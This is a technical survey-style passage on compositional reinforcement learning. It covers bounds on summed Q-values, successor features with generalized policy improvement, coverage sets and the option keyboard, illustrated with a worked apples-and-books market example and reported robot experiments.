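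An agent that has to learn a function of the weights could instead learn the combined Q-function, with the weights as an input. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which classifies ways of handling new rewards without further training, calls this method direct, as opposed to compositional methods, which learn an intermediate quantity and reconstruct the value function from it. Hunt and colleagues tested the direct approach and found that it could be harder to learn. It also requires the agent to see every component's rewards during training, so it doesn't suit components that learned separately.

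### Bounds for other combinations

In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) use the correction with any bounded function of the component rewards, such as their minimum or maximum, not just their average. The agent applies the same function to the component Q-functions and then learns the remaining error.

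They show that this error is itself the optimal value function of another reinforcement learning problem, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find the correction. In that problem, the agent has a default policy derived from the uncorrected values and departs from it only where the extra reward justifies doing so. In a small spiral maze where the goal was to reach either the left or the bottom wall, the correction converged much faster than the combined value function did from scratch. The computation used a complete model of the maze, so the result shows a saving in calculation but not how much real experience an agent would save.

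*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* (2023) starts from the same fact, that the gap between any estimate and the true soft optimum is another optimal value function. It also examines when a combination needs no correction. In states that end the task, the agent has to combine the values in the same way as the rewards. In other states, combining them this way generally doesn't give the exact optimal value.

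A further result concerns agents without any entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that, for such agents, nothing could guarantee how close the summed values are to the truth. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, gave a guarantee for them as well. For rewards added with positive weights, the summed values exceed the true ones by at most Ĉ, where

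$$\hat{C}(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i^{*}(s',a') - \max_{a'} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{*}(s',a') + \max_{a'} \hat{C}(s',a')\right]$$

The first two terms compare letting each component choose its own next action with making them all share one. The difference between these terms serves the same purpose as the divergence does for soft policies.

With a weight of 1 on each reward in the market example, these bounds put the value of the trip to the house between 1.08 and 1.26 (the true value is 1.08) and the value of the trip to the market between 0 and 1.8 (the true value is 0.9). The ranges overlap, so an agent that knew both still couldn't tell which destination was better. The corresponding bound on the loss for the trip to the market is 16.2, while the agent actually loses 0.9 by waiting forever.

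Adamczyk and colleagues use Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, to recover the soft lemma as a special case. They also give a cruder bound that needs no recursion, which is the largest single-step gap divided by 1 − γ. In the market example the largest gap is 0.18, so the bound is 1.8 for every action. They leave open how tight their bounds are.

Loose bounds can still help during training. Adamczyk and colleagues trained an agent on a 6-by-6 grid to reach rewards on either the left or the bottom side, after it had learned to reach each side separately. The true value of an action in the new task could not be lower than the larger of its two old values. When they penalised the network for estimates below this limit, such errors disappeared sooner than with the other methods they tried. Used this way, the bound rules out some wrong estimates, but the agent still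 has to train on the combined task.

### The robot experiments

Haarnoja and colleagues got better experimental results than one would expect from the bounds. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a cylinder across a table, with one policy for each of four goals: three positions from left to right, and one towards the bottom. A policy with a left-to-right goal could leave the cylinder anywhere from top to bottom, and soft policies tend to use that freedom. Combining the bottom goal with each of the others gave three exact target points.

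They compared soft Q-learning with two algorithms that don't reward entropy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a single action for each state. Normalized advantage functions (NAF) restrict the Q-function to a quadratic with one peak. The table gives the average distance between the cylinder and the target, first for the combined policies and then for policies trained directly on the target.

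| Target | Soft, combined | Soft, direct | DDPG, combined | DDPG, direct | NAF, combined | NAF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Bottom middle | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Bottom right | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The combined soft policies did about as well as the ones trained directly, and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. One of the component policies never pushed the cylinder near the point where the two goals meet, but the combined policy pushed it there. DDPG policies also combined well, although they are deterministic and the theorem doesn't cover them. NAF gave both the best result and the worst. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a method needs entropy bonuses to combine well on a simple task.

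Extracting a policy from the averaged Q-function also took almost no time compared with learning the combined task from scratch, and it reused data from the component tasks. Soft Q-learning trained directly on the combined task with the same data failed to converge in a reasonable time.

The last test used a real robot arm. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks, and did so in all 20 trials without an obstacle. Another had learned to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. The researchers then ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but stacked the blocks in 30 per cent of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time.

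These goals were compatible. A cylinder can be at the left and at the bottom at once, and both Lego policies moved the block towards the same place, differing mainly in the route. Unlike the market, neither experiment made the robot give up one goal for the other. The Lego test also used only one fixed obstacle, and ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 75 per cent.

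## Successor features and the guarantee of generalized policy improvement

Summed optimal values are too high because each component value is calculated for a different future. An agent can avoid this problem by evaluating each of its policies separately on the combined reward. Successor features let it evaluate a policy under new reward weights with little computation, and generalized policy improvement (GPI) gives it a rule for choosing actions based on several evaluations.

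### Successor features

Suppose that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w = \sum_k \phi_k(s,a,s')\, w_k$$

The features φ describe what happened on the step, and the weight vector *w* specifies how much each feature currently counts toward the reward. In the market example, the features are the amounts of apples and books, so dinner has features (0.6, 0.6), and the combined reward has weights (1, 1).

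Putting this reward into the definition of an action value gives

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 + \gamma\, \phi_2 + \dots\right] \cdot w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the first and second steps. The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same on every step. What remains, ψ, is the list of successor features: the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action *a* and then follows π. The idea extends Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state under a fixed policy.

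The policy that is best for apples alone goes to the market and takes apples. Its successor features for the trip to the market are (0.9, 0). The trip is worth 0.9 with weights of (1, 1) and 2.7 with weights of (3, 1). If the agent comes to dislike apples and the weights become (−1, 1), the trip is worth −0.9. Each evaluation takes one multiplication per feature and one addition, and the agent doesn't have to try the policy again.

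Successor features follow the same kind of recursion as ordinary values:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

Each feature takes the place of a reward, so any method that learns action values can learn successor features. If the agent isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them by regression from the rewards it observes, which is usually far easier than learning a new policy.

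Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features does not limit an agent with a single known reward, because that reward can serve as the only feature. The assumption becomes restrictive when the agent encounters new rewards. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, proved that the rewards of already learned tasks can replace a hidden set of features without loss if those features generate the rewards and the learned tasks include as many linearly independent rewards as there are features. Any weighted sum of the hidden features is then also a weighted sum of the learned rewards.

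When the features are the components' rewards, each successor feature is an ordinary action value. It measures how well one component's policy does on the reward of the same component or another. Ten components give 100 such value functions. The table shows the four values for waiting at the market.

| Policy the agent follows after waiting | Apple value | Book value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for apples | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
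| Best for books | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the optimal values adds the 0.9 from each row, which gives 1.8. Using successor features means summing within a single row, so each total is a return that the agent could get.

Hunt and colleagues point out that the agent must observe every feature during training to learn the extra entries. A component that learned only about apples, for example, has no estimate of how many books its policy would collect. Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction doesn't require observing every feature.

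### Choosing among several policies

Successor features evaluate policies but don't choose between them. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, lists this among their main limitations: they can't directly produce an optimal policy for a new reward. GPI supplies a choice, though not always the optimal one. Given policies π₁ to πₙ, it takes

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\, \max_i\, Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

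where all the values are for the current combined reward. For each action, the agent asks how well it could do by taking that action and then following the most suitable of its old policies. It takes the action with the best answer, and repeats the comparison in the next state.

GPI needs only these values, however the agent obtained them. Successor features make the method practical. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent had to evaluate each old policy from scratch, it might do better to spend the same effort repeatedly improving a single policy.

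At the market, GPI assigns a value of 1 to taking apples or books and 0.9 to waiting. The agent therefore takes something immediately, whereas the agent with summed values waited forever.

At the house, dinner has a value of 1.2 under either old policy, and the agent eats it, although neither policy would have. GPI can therefore select a compromise action that no component would select, which Arbi-Q can't do. At the start, however, GPI assigns the house a value of only 0.63, because neither old policy would eat dinner on arrival. The agent goes to the market and earns 0.9 instead of the 1.08 it would have earned by eating dinner at the house.

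Negative weights need no special treatment. With weights of 1 for apples and −1 for books, the summed values at the start are zero for both destinations. But GPI correctly evaluates the apple policy at 0.9 for the market and 0.63 for the house, so the agent goes to the market for apples, which is the best plan.

### Why the new policy is never worse

Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the values are exact, the GPI policy satisfies

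$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

in every state and for every action. This is not obvious, because the agent may switch between old policies at every step, and the maximum on the right is not usually the value function of any single policy.

The proof starts from that maximum, *Q*_max, and checks it against what the new policy would do one step later. The tool for this is the new policy's Bellman operator, which turns any estimate *Q* into a new estimate:

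$$(T^{\pi}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

It counts the immediate reward exactly, lets the new policy choose the next action, and uses the old estimate for everything after that. Applying it to *Q*_max gives, for any old policy π_i,

$$\begin{aligned}
(T^{\pi}Q_{\max})(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\right] \\
&\ge r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q_{\max}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right] \\
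&\ge r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right] \\
&= Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the new policy takes the action with the highest *Q*_max. The second replaces that action with the one π_i would have taken, which can't have a higher value. The third replaces the maximum over policies with the value under π_i, which can't be higher either. The last line is the definition of π_i's value.

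Because this holds for every old policy, applying the operator once never lowers *Q*_max anywhere. The operator also preserves order, so if one estimate is at least as high as another everywhere, it remains so after the operator is applied to both. Further applications therefore can't lower the estimate either. With repeated application, the estimate converges to the true value of the new policy, so that value is at least *Q*_max everywhere.

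In the market example, one application raises the value of going to the house from 0.63 to 1.08, because the GPI policy would eat dinner there. It leaves everything else unchanged. But the agent chose its destination using the value of 0.63.

If the reward stays fixed, the agent could add the new policy to its set and apply GPI again. Barreto and colleagues note that the new policy would dominate all the old ones, so the agent could discard them and the second step would be ordinary policy improvement. GPI is most useful when the agent evaluates many policies in parallel, or when the reward changes and an old policy may become the best again.

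The guarantee rules out the failure that affects summed values. If any component policy earns combined reward from a state, the GPI policy earns at least as much from there, provided the values are exact. The GPI policy can still stay in place if all its component policies do.

### When the values are wrong

A learning agent has only estimates. Suppose that every estimated value is within ε of the true one, in every state, for every action and for every old policy. The guarantee becomes

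$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof follows the same steps but starts from the maximum of the estimates. Applying the operator once may lower this maximum by up to (1 + γ)ε. Of this, γε arises because the estimates of next-step values may be too low, and ε because the estimate at the start may be too high. Each further application may lower it again, with the bound shrinking by a factor of γ each time, so the total loss is at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). The estimated maximum may also be up to ε below the true one, which brings the bound to 2ε/(1 − γ).

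At a discount factor of 0.9 the multiplier is 20, and at 0.99 it is 200. An agent at the market can lose the full amount the bound allows, so the multiplier is not just an artefact of a cautious proof. Suppose the agent underestimates the values of taking apples and taking books by 0.05 each, and overestimates the value of waiting by 0.05. All three then have an estimated value of 0.95. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, it does so again on every later step and earns nothing. Its value is then 1 lower than that of either old policy, which is exactly 20 × 0.05.

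An agent that picked one old policy at the start and kept to it would lose at most 2ε from the same errors, because it would make only one comparison. In this case it would get its apples or its books. But it would give up the benefit of switching, and it would miss the dinner if it started at the house.

An average error of 0.05 is not enough for the guarantee, because a single bad estimate in a rarely visited state can determine the agent's choice there. Taking the maximum also tends to select estimates that are too high. If several policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the higher of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Adding policies raises the guaranteed minimum when the values are exact, but when they are noisy it also gives the agent more chances to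 act on a wrong estimate.

Barreto and colleagues were aware of this. In their first experiment, the agent kept updating the successor features of whichever old policy had supplied the highest value. If an overestimate led the agent to take an action, the resulting experience helped correct the overestimate.

### How far from optimal?

Doing at least as well as the old policies is not worth much if they are all poor at the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore also compared GPI with the best possible policy. If each old policy is optimal for its own weight vector *w*_j, the loss on a task with weights *w* is at most

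$$Q^{*}_w(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon\right)$$

where φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector. An agent that has solved a similar task before should do well on the new one.

If two reward functions never differ by more than δ on any step, the values of any fixed policy under them differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and so do the optimal values. Moving from an old task to the new one can therefore lower the value of the old task's optimal policy by up to δ/(1 − γ) and raise the optimal value by up to the same amount. The old policy is then at most 2δ/(1 − γ) short of optimal on the new task, and so is GPI, which does at least as well as the old policy.

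The 2019 extension covers rewards that the features can't express. Let *r* be the true reward, *r̂* a nearby reward that the features can express, and *r*_j the rewards of the solved tasks. The agent evaluates its old policies under *r̂*, and its loss under *r* is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert r - \hat r \rVert_{\infty} + \min_j \lVert \hat r - r_j \rVert_{\infty} + \varepsilon\right)$$

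where the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference over all states and actions. The three terms are the part of the reward outside the features, the distance to the nearest solved task, and the estimation error.

In the market example, the features express the reward exactly and the values are exact, so only the distance between weights contributes to the bound. The weights (1, 1) are a distance of 1 from both the apple weights (1, 0) and the book weights (0, 1). The bound on the loss is 20, but the actual loss is 0.18, and no policy in the example can earn more than 1.2 from any state.

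Under the GPI policy, the action values of both trips are optimal, at 0.9 and 1.08, so the agent's entire loss of 0.18 comes from choosing the wrong trip at the start. The published bound is for action values, but the same argument gives the same bound for state values, which include this choice.

**Reward outside the features.** Suppose the agent also enjoys company at dinner, worth 0.5, but no feature records it. If the other weights stay at 1, the best return from the start is now 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53. The agent still goes to the market for a return of 0.9, which is 0.63 less than the best, and the bound rises from 20 to 30. Training more policies on apples and books would still leave company out of the features.

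The distance between two tasks' weights is a crude measure of how different the tasks are. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 0) only doubles the reward for apples, so the apple policy is still optimal and the loss is zero. But the task has moved a distance of 1, which raises the bound on the loss to 20. Rescaling each solved task's reward before measuring the distance fixes this, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Rescaling doesn't help with the weights (1, 1), since every multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1) is at least 1 away from them.

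Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of weights with solved tasks, so that any new task is close to a solved one. Under the bound, a square grid would need about 80,000 solved tasks to guarantee a loss below 0.1 in the market example for all weights between −1 and 1. But the example has only 18 deterministic policies, so nearly all the grid points would share a policy with others.

Solved tasks can also span every reward without providing useful behaviour. In Barreto and colleagues' counterexample, the old tasks all penalise picking up objects. Changing the sign of their rewards can express any task with positive rewards, but the best policy for each old task is to stand still. These policies therefore give GPI little help when the agent should collect something. Barreto and colleagues left open how to choose a "behavioural basis", a set of policies that would make GPI work well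 across all the tasks.

The **estimation error** term covers errors in both the successor features and the weights, since the agent multiplies the two. Unlike the distance term, it can shrink as the agent gains experience with the tasks it already knows.

The terms also interact. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* computed all three exactly in a four-room grid with 104 states, using features that record which block of cells the agent is in. With smaller blocks, the features could express more rewards, and the first error eventually vanished. But the space of possible tasks also grew, so a fixed number of old policies covered it less well. This increased the second error, and the total stayed about the same.

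### Tighter bounds

The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for the possibility that the old and new rewards disagree as much as possible on every step, forever. An agent that has already learned value functions knows more than this. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, used those values to bound the best attainable return from both sides. For a combined reward with non-negative weights α_i, not all zero, exact values give

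$$\max_i V^{\pi_i}(s) \;\le\; V^{*}(s) \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, V_i^{*}(s)$$

where *V*^{π_i} is what old policy *i* earns in combined reward and *V*_i* is the best attainable return for component *i* alone. The upper limit holds because summed optimal values are never too low.

At the start of the market example, the floor is 0.9 and the ceiling is 1.8, so an agent that uses GPI can lose at most 0.9. This is five times the actual loss but far below 20. Estimation errors widen these limits only by their weighted size, without the factor of 1/(1 − γ), but they can still make a GPI agent fall further below the floor, as in the example with the tied values.

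In Nemecek and Parr's method, the agent divides the gap by the floor and learns a new policy if the result exceeds a threshold. In the market example the ratio is 1, so an agent whose threshold is a possible improvement of 10 or 20 per cent would train on the combined task.

Each new policy can then tighten the limits for other tasks. Suppose the agent has learned the dinner plan for weights of (1, 1), and the weights change to (1, 0.5). The components alone give a ceiling of 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. But the new weights are also half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, 0), which gives a ceiling of 0.54 + 0.45 = 0.99. The floor is 0.9, so the agent's apple policy is at most 0.09 below optimal. The method solves a small linear program to find the combination with the lowest ceiling.

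Nemecek and Parr also show that the original distance bound is close to the best possible if one knows only the reward functions. Better bounds therefore need some knowledge of the environment or of the values in it. Recent work has mostly extended the older kind of bound to new settings. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) applies GPI to two-player turn-based games, and again bounds the loss using the largest difference between rewards. The restated bound in the zero-shot framework has the same three sources of error.

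All these results assume that only the reward changes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) stresses that the standard methods don't apply when the environment starts responding differently to actions. If the market started closing after one step, the old successor features for waiting there would be wrong for any choice of weights.

### The soft version

Hunt and colleagues proved the same guarantee for agents that are also rewarded for randomness. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to

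$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)\right)$$

where α is the temperature and the values are soft Q-functions for the combined reward. The resulting policy has a soft value at least as high as that of every old policy, in every state.

Their soft successor features add the policy's future entropy bonus to every feature, so the weights must sum to 1 for the total to count the bonus once. With a weight of a half on each component and a temperature of 0.05, the averaged values kept the agent waiting at the market. In the same setting, soft GPI assigns a value of 0.46 to waiting and 0.5 to taking either good. The agent waits about 19 per cent of the time and achieves more than 99 per cent of the best soft value.

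Hunt and colleagues describe adding values as optimistic and GPI as pessimistic, because GPI acts on a lower bound for what the agent could earn. Pessimism prevents the endless waiting but doesn't make the agent choose the house at the start. The old policies would still mostly take apples or books there, so the evaluation gives little credit for dinner.

### The experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested successor features with GPI in a simulated space of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal and could pick up 12 objects from three classes on the way. The reward for each class was a random number between −1 and 1, and the experimenters redrew all three every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in total. The agent was told when the task changed and stored the successor features of each policy it learned.

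Its average return was more than double that of an agent using probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that sometimes follows an old policy while learning a new one. The policy-reuse agent's return was about twice that of an agent that learned every task from scratch. Another version of the successor-feature agent, which had to learn its features from data collected in the first 20 tasks, reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features, perhaps because the learned features gave it a signal in more places.

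The bound gave no reason to expect such a large benefit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier is 40, so a distance of 0.33 to the nearest solved task allows a loss of 13, more than the 12 objects and the goal could be worth together. Even after 250 random tasks, the typical distance is about 0.2, which allows a loss of 8.

The second test used a simulated robot arm with two joints and 12 target positions, four of which were used for training. Whenever the agent practised one of the four, its performance also improved on the other targets, including the eight for which it had learned no dedicated policy. Those eight test targets were not entirely new to it, however. Its features were the distances to all 12 positions, so during training it also learned how each policy affected its distance to the test targets.

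In the follow-up, Barreto and colleagues made the collecting task harder. The agent moved through a three-dimensional room and saw only images from its own viewpoint. The room contained five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and a new object appeared whenever the agent picked one up. The agent first learned four base tasks, each rewarding one type of object. It then faced new combinations, such as collecting two types or collecting one while avoiding another.

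One version of the agent learned only the new weights and left its old policies unchanged. It performed well almost immediately because learning the weights is a regression problem. Agents that learned the new tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning took much longer, although they eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks. Another version used GPI from the start while also learning a policy for the new task, and it did best on almost all the new tasks.

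The agent also handled negative weights, sometimes much better than the alternatives, although it had seen only positive rewards in the base tasks. The researchers then replaced the base tasks with a set whose rewards did not distinguish hats from balloons. Performance sometimes fell on tasks that rewarded the two differently, but usually not by much.

GPI is well suited to collecting objects. An agent that picks up a ball can still go for a hat afterwards, so following one old policy for a few steps rarely stops another from doing well later. At the market, however, taking the apples ends the episode, and the best plan from the start requires a choice at the house that neither old policy would make.

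## Tasks whose best policy resembles none of the learned ones

In the market example, GPI sends the agent to the market because it estimates the value of the house from what the apple and book policies would do there. It scores each action as if the agent would follow one of the old policies afterwards, so it accounts for only one departure from them. That is enough when the agent is already at the house, but from the start, the best plan departs from the old policies twice, first in choosing the destination and then in choosing the meal.

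No other way of combining these numbers would solve the problem. Suppose the house stopped serving dinner. The market would then be the better destination, but the component values and successor features of both trips would stay the same, because neither component policy ever eats dinner. A rule that uses only those numbers would therefore pick the same destination in both cases and be wrong in one of them. To choose correctly in both, the agent needs more information, which it could get by looking ahead from the house with a model of the environment or by learning about combinations of goals before it has to choose.

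### Separate and shared rewards

Hunt and colleagues compared averaged soft values, soft GPI, divergence correction and a Q-function that takes the weights as an input. They designed the tasks to show where each method fails.

In an 8-by-8 grid with diagonal moves, GPI did well when the goals excluded each other, as going left and going right do. The best policy for such a pair resembles one of the learned policies. Averaging the values did badly on these pairs because the agent didn't commit to a direction. When the goals were going left and going up, which are compatible, averaging worked well, but GPI often failed to serve both at once. Evaluating a soft policy for going left gives the agent little reason to head for the top-left corner, probably because that policy is about equally likely to drift up or down.

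Both methods failed on the "tricky" task. One corner of the grid has two separate rewards, each worth 1 for one of the goals. The opposite corner has a shared reward worth 0.75 for both goals. With equal weights, each separate reward is worth 0.5 and the shared one 0.75, so the agent should go for the shared reward. But both component policies head for the corner with the separate rewards, just as both components prefer the market to the house. Divergence correction found the best policy for all three pairs of goals.

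The researchers then rebuilt the tricky task for four simulated bodies: a point that moves in two dimensions, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant".

| Body | Averaged values | GPI | Weights as input | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | poor | missed the shared reward | found the shared reward | found the shared reward |
| Arm | mostly a separate reward | mostly a separate reward | found the shared reward | found the shared reward |
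| Jumping ball | poor | largely succeeded | largely succeeded | largely succeeded |
| Ant | poor | almost always succeeded | poor | almost always succeeded |

GPI therefore succeeded on two of the four bodies, although the argument about the missing dinner suggests it should fail. That argument applies to component policies that never choose the compromise, but soft policies sometimes choose it. In the market example, a soft apple policy at a temperature of 0.1 would eat dinner on 27 per cent of its visits to the house. This would raise the expected combined reward at the house from 0.7 to 0.83, still less than the 0.95 that the same policy would earn at the market. With slightly different rewards, an increase of this size could change the decision.

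Hunt and colleagues report that GPI's performance depended noticeably on the temperature. But they also used different discount factors (0.9 for the ball, 0.95 for the ant, and 0.99 for the point mass and the arm), so their results don't isolate the reason for GPI's success.

The shared reward was also hard to discover. For the arm and the ball, the components' own exploration was not enough, so the researchers had to train an extra policy to seek out the reward. This policy supplied training data but took no part in the final choice.

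In another test, the ant had two goals that it could not achieve together, with no shared reward. Averaging the values left it between the two targets. GPI and divergence correction both did well, and the Q-function with weights as an input did slightly worse. Divergence correction was thus the only method that worked in every test, but it requires learning in advance how each pair of policies conflicts under different weights.

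### Covering every weighting

An agent with a third policy for going to the house and eating dinner would have no trouble at the start, because GPI would value the trip to the house at 1.08. The difficulty is knowing which extra policies to learn. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) addresses this with a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the features whose weights are zero or positive and add up to 1.

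GPI over such a set is always optimal from the agent's usual starting states, because for each choice of weights the set contains an optimal policy, and GPI never does worse than any policy it evaluates. If the set is incomplete, GPI falls short of the optimum by no more than the best single policy in the set does.

Their algorithm begins with the weightings that count only one feature. In the market example, let *w* be the weight on apples and 1 − *w* the weight on books. From the starting state, the apple policy is worth 0.9*w* and the book policy 0.9(1 − *w*). The better of the two is worth least at *w* = 0.5, where both are worth 0.45. The algorithm trains a new policy at this weighting, called a corner weight, and finds the dinner plan, which is worth 0.54 there.

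The largest shortfall always occurs at a corner weight. Between two corners, the value of the best known policy is a straight line in *w*. The optimal value is the maximum of many straight lines, so it can only curve upwards, and the gap between the two values is largest at one of the corners.

Adding the dinner plan creates new corners at *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.6. Training at those weights finds no better policy, so the algorithm stops. It has solved five tasks and kept three policies, which together cover every non-negative weighting. By comparison, the distance bound for GPI required about 80,000 solved tasks, though that figure also covered negative weights.

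GPI can still choose badly when some weights are negative. If the agent dislikes apples and books equally, it should go to the market and wait there forever, without penalty. With these three policies, GPI instead sends it to the house to take one of the goods, for a return of −0.63. A designer who expects such preferences has to account for them when building the set of policies.

In a test where a submarine had to weigh the value of treasures against the time needed to reach them, Alegre and colleagues found that GPI could reproduce the whole coverage set from three learned policies. In another test, a simulated arm had to reach mixtures of four targets. Their algorithm solved the problem after learning five policies, while training on randomly chosen weights had not matched it after three times as many. A rival method trained each new policy on the weights for which the existing policies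 earned least, and it stopped with an incomplete set. Low return is a poor guide to what the agent should learn next, because it can mean that no policy would do better on those weights.

The number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. An agent with many goals may have to learn an unmanageable number of combinations before it can be sure of finding every good compromise.

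### Choosing weights as actions

Another approach keeps the set of policies small and adds a second learner that chooses the weights for GPI. *The Option Keyboard* (2021), by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, compares the component policies to piano keys and mixtures of weights to chords. The second learner, called the player, chooses a chord, and GPI controls the agent with those weights until stopping has the highest value. The player then chooses again, whereas ordinary GPI keeps the same weights throughout.

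One test was a foraging game with two nutrients and three kinds of food. Both nutrients fell at every step and the agent had to keep them within limits, so the usefulness of each food kept changing. The agent learned one skill for each nutrient, and the player chose among eight mixtures of these skills that could seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient. The mixtures produced useful behaviour even when the two basic skills were of little use alone.

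In the other test, a four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, and the player combined these skills to chase a moving target. Allowing more directions slowed the player's learning but improved its final performance. Replacing GPI with summed values lowered performance, with or without entropy bonuses.

With a keyboard, the agent can reach the dinner using only the apple and book policies. If the player starts with weights of −1 and −1, the trip to the market is worth −0.9 under either policy and the trip to the house −0.63, so GPI sends the agent to the house. There the player switches to weights of 1 and 1, and the agent eats dinner. To get more of both goods, the agent has to act for one step as if it disliked them, so the weights no longer describe what it values. The player can only learn to choose weights this way by training on the combined task.

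*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the policies a keyboard needs. The method trains the player on many weightings, then checks whether any action would improve on the player's choices. If one would, the existing policies can't express the best behaviour, so the agent learns a new policy. The paper proves that the final set lets the player act optimally for every non-negative weighting, with no more policies than a coverage set has.

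In the market example, the dinner policy is enough by itself if it also has a rule for what to do at the market, such as taking apples, even though it normally goes to the house. With all the weight on apples, GPI prefers the market, and the player can switch the weights on arrival to obtain either good. This one policy replaces the three in the coverage set, but the player has to know which weights to use in each state for every task. In such a small problem, learning those weights is no easier than learning the actions directly. Keyboards save more effort in long tasks, where the same weights can remain suitable for many steps.

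In the experiments, the keyboard used half of the agent's experience in each round to train the player and half to train new policies, whereas the coverage-set method could use all of it to train policies. With only two or three policies, the keyboard still came close to the best possible return in a simulated mining task. In a task where a robot arm moved a block, its advantage over the coverage-set method grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

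A keyboard can also handle some goals that no fixed weighting expresses. In a 10-by-10 grid, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching any of another. The keyboard agent learned to do this, while a standard deep reinforcement learning agent trained from scratch failed. The method is guaranteed to have suitable policies for such a task if, in every state, the best action is optimal for some fixed weighting.

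### Weights as an input

Instead of storing separate policies, an agent can train one neural network that takes the weights as an input and returns action values for them. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, combined this idea with successor features and GPI. Their network takes a description of a policy as its input, and that description can be the weights for which the policy is best. The agent can then evaluate the policy for one set of weights on a task with another:

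$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z) \cdot w$$

Here *w* describes the current task and *z* the policy. Setting *z* equal to *w* selects the policy that should suit the current task. Applying GPI over several values of *z* lets the agent fall back on policies for other weights if the network's output for the new task is poor.

The result then depends on how well the network generalises. Suppose it had trained only on the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and estimated successor features for the midpoint by averaging. For the combined reward, it would value the trip to the house at 0.63 and the trip to the market at 0.9. GPI already had these values, and the network would still not have found the dinner. To find it, the network has to train on weightings for which dinner is the best choice.

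### Behavioural foundation models

Some recent systems train on a wide range of tasks before anyone specifies a reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a behavioural foundation model as a model that can produce near-optimal policies for any reward in a given environment with little or no further computation. Researchers also call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

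During training, the model learns features of the environment's states from data without rewards. It also draws random vectors of weights on these features and learns a policy for each, using a single network that takes the vector as input. When somebody later supplies a reward, the model finds the weights that best reproduce that reward from the features and runs the corresponding policy.

If the features were apples and books and the model drew weight vectors evenly from all directions, the dinner plan would be optimal for about 6 per cent of those vectors. The model could therefore learn the plan during training and retrieve it when a user asked for equal amounts of both goods, instead of assembling it from an apple policy and a book policy.

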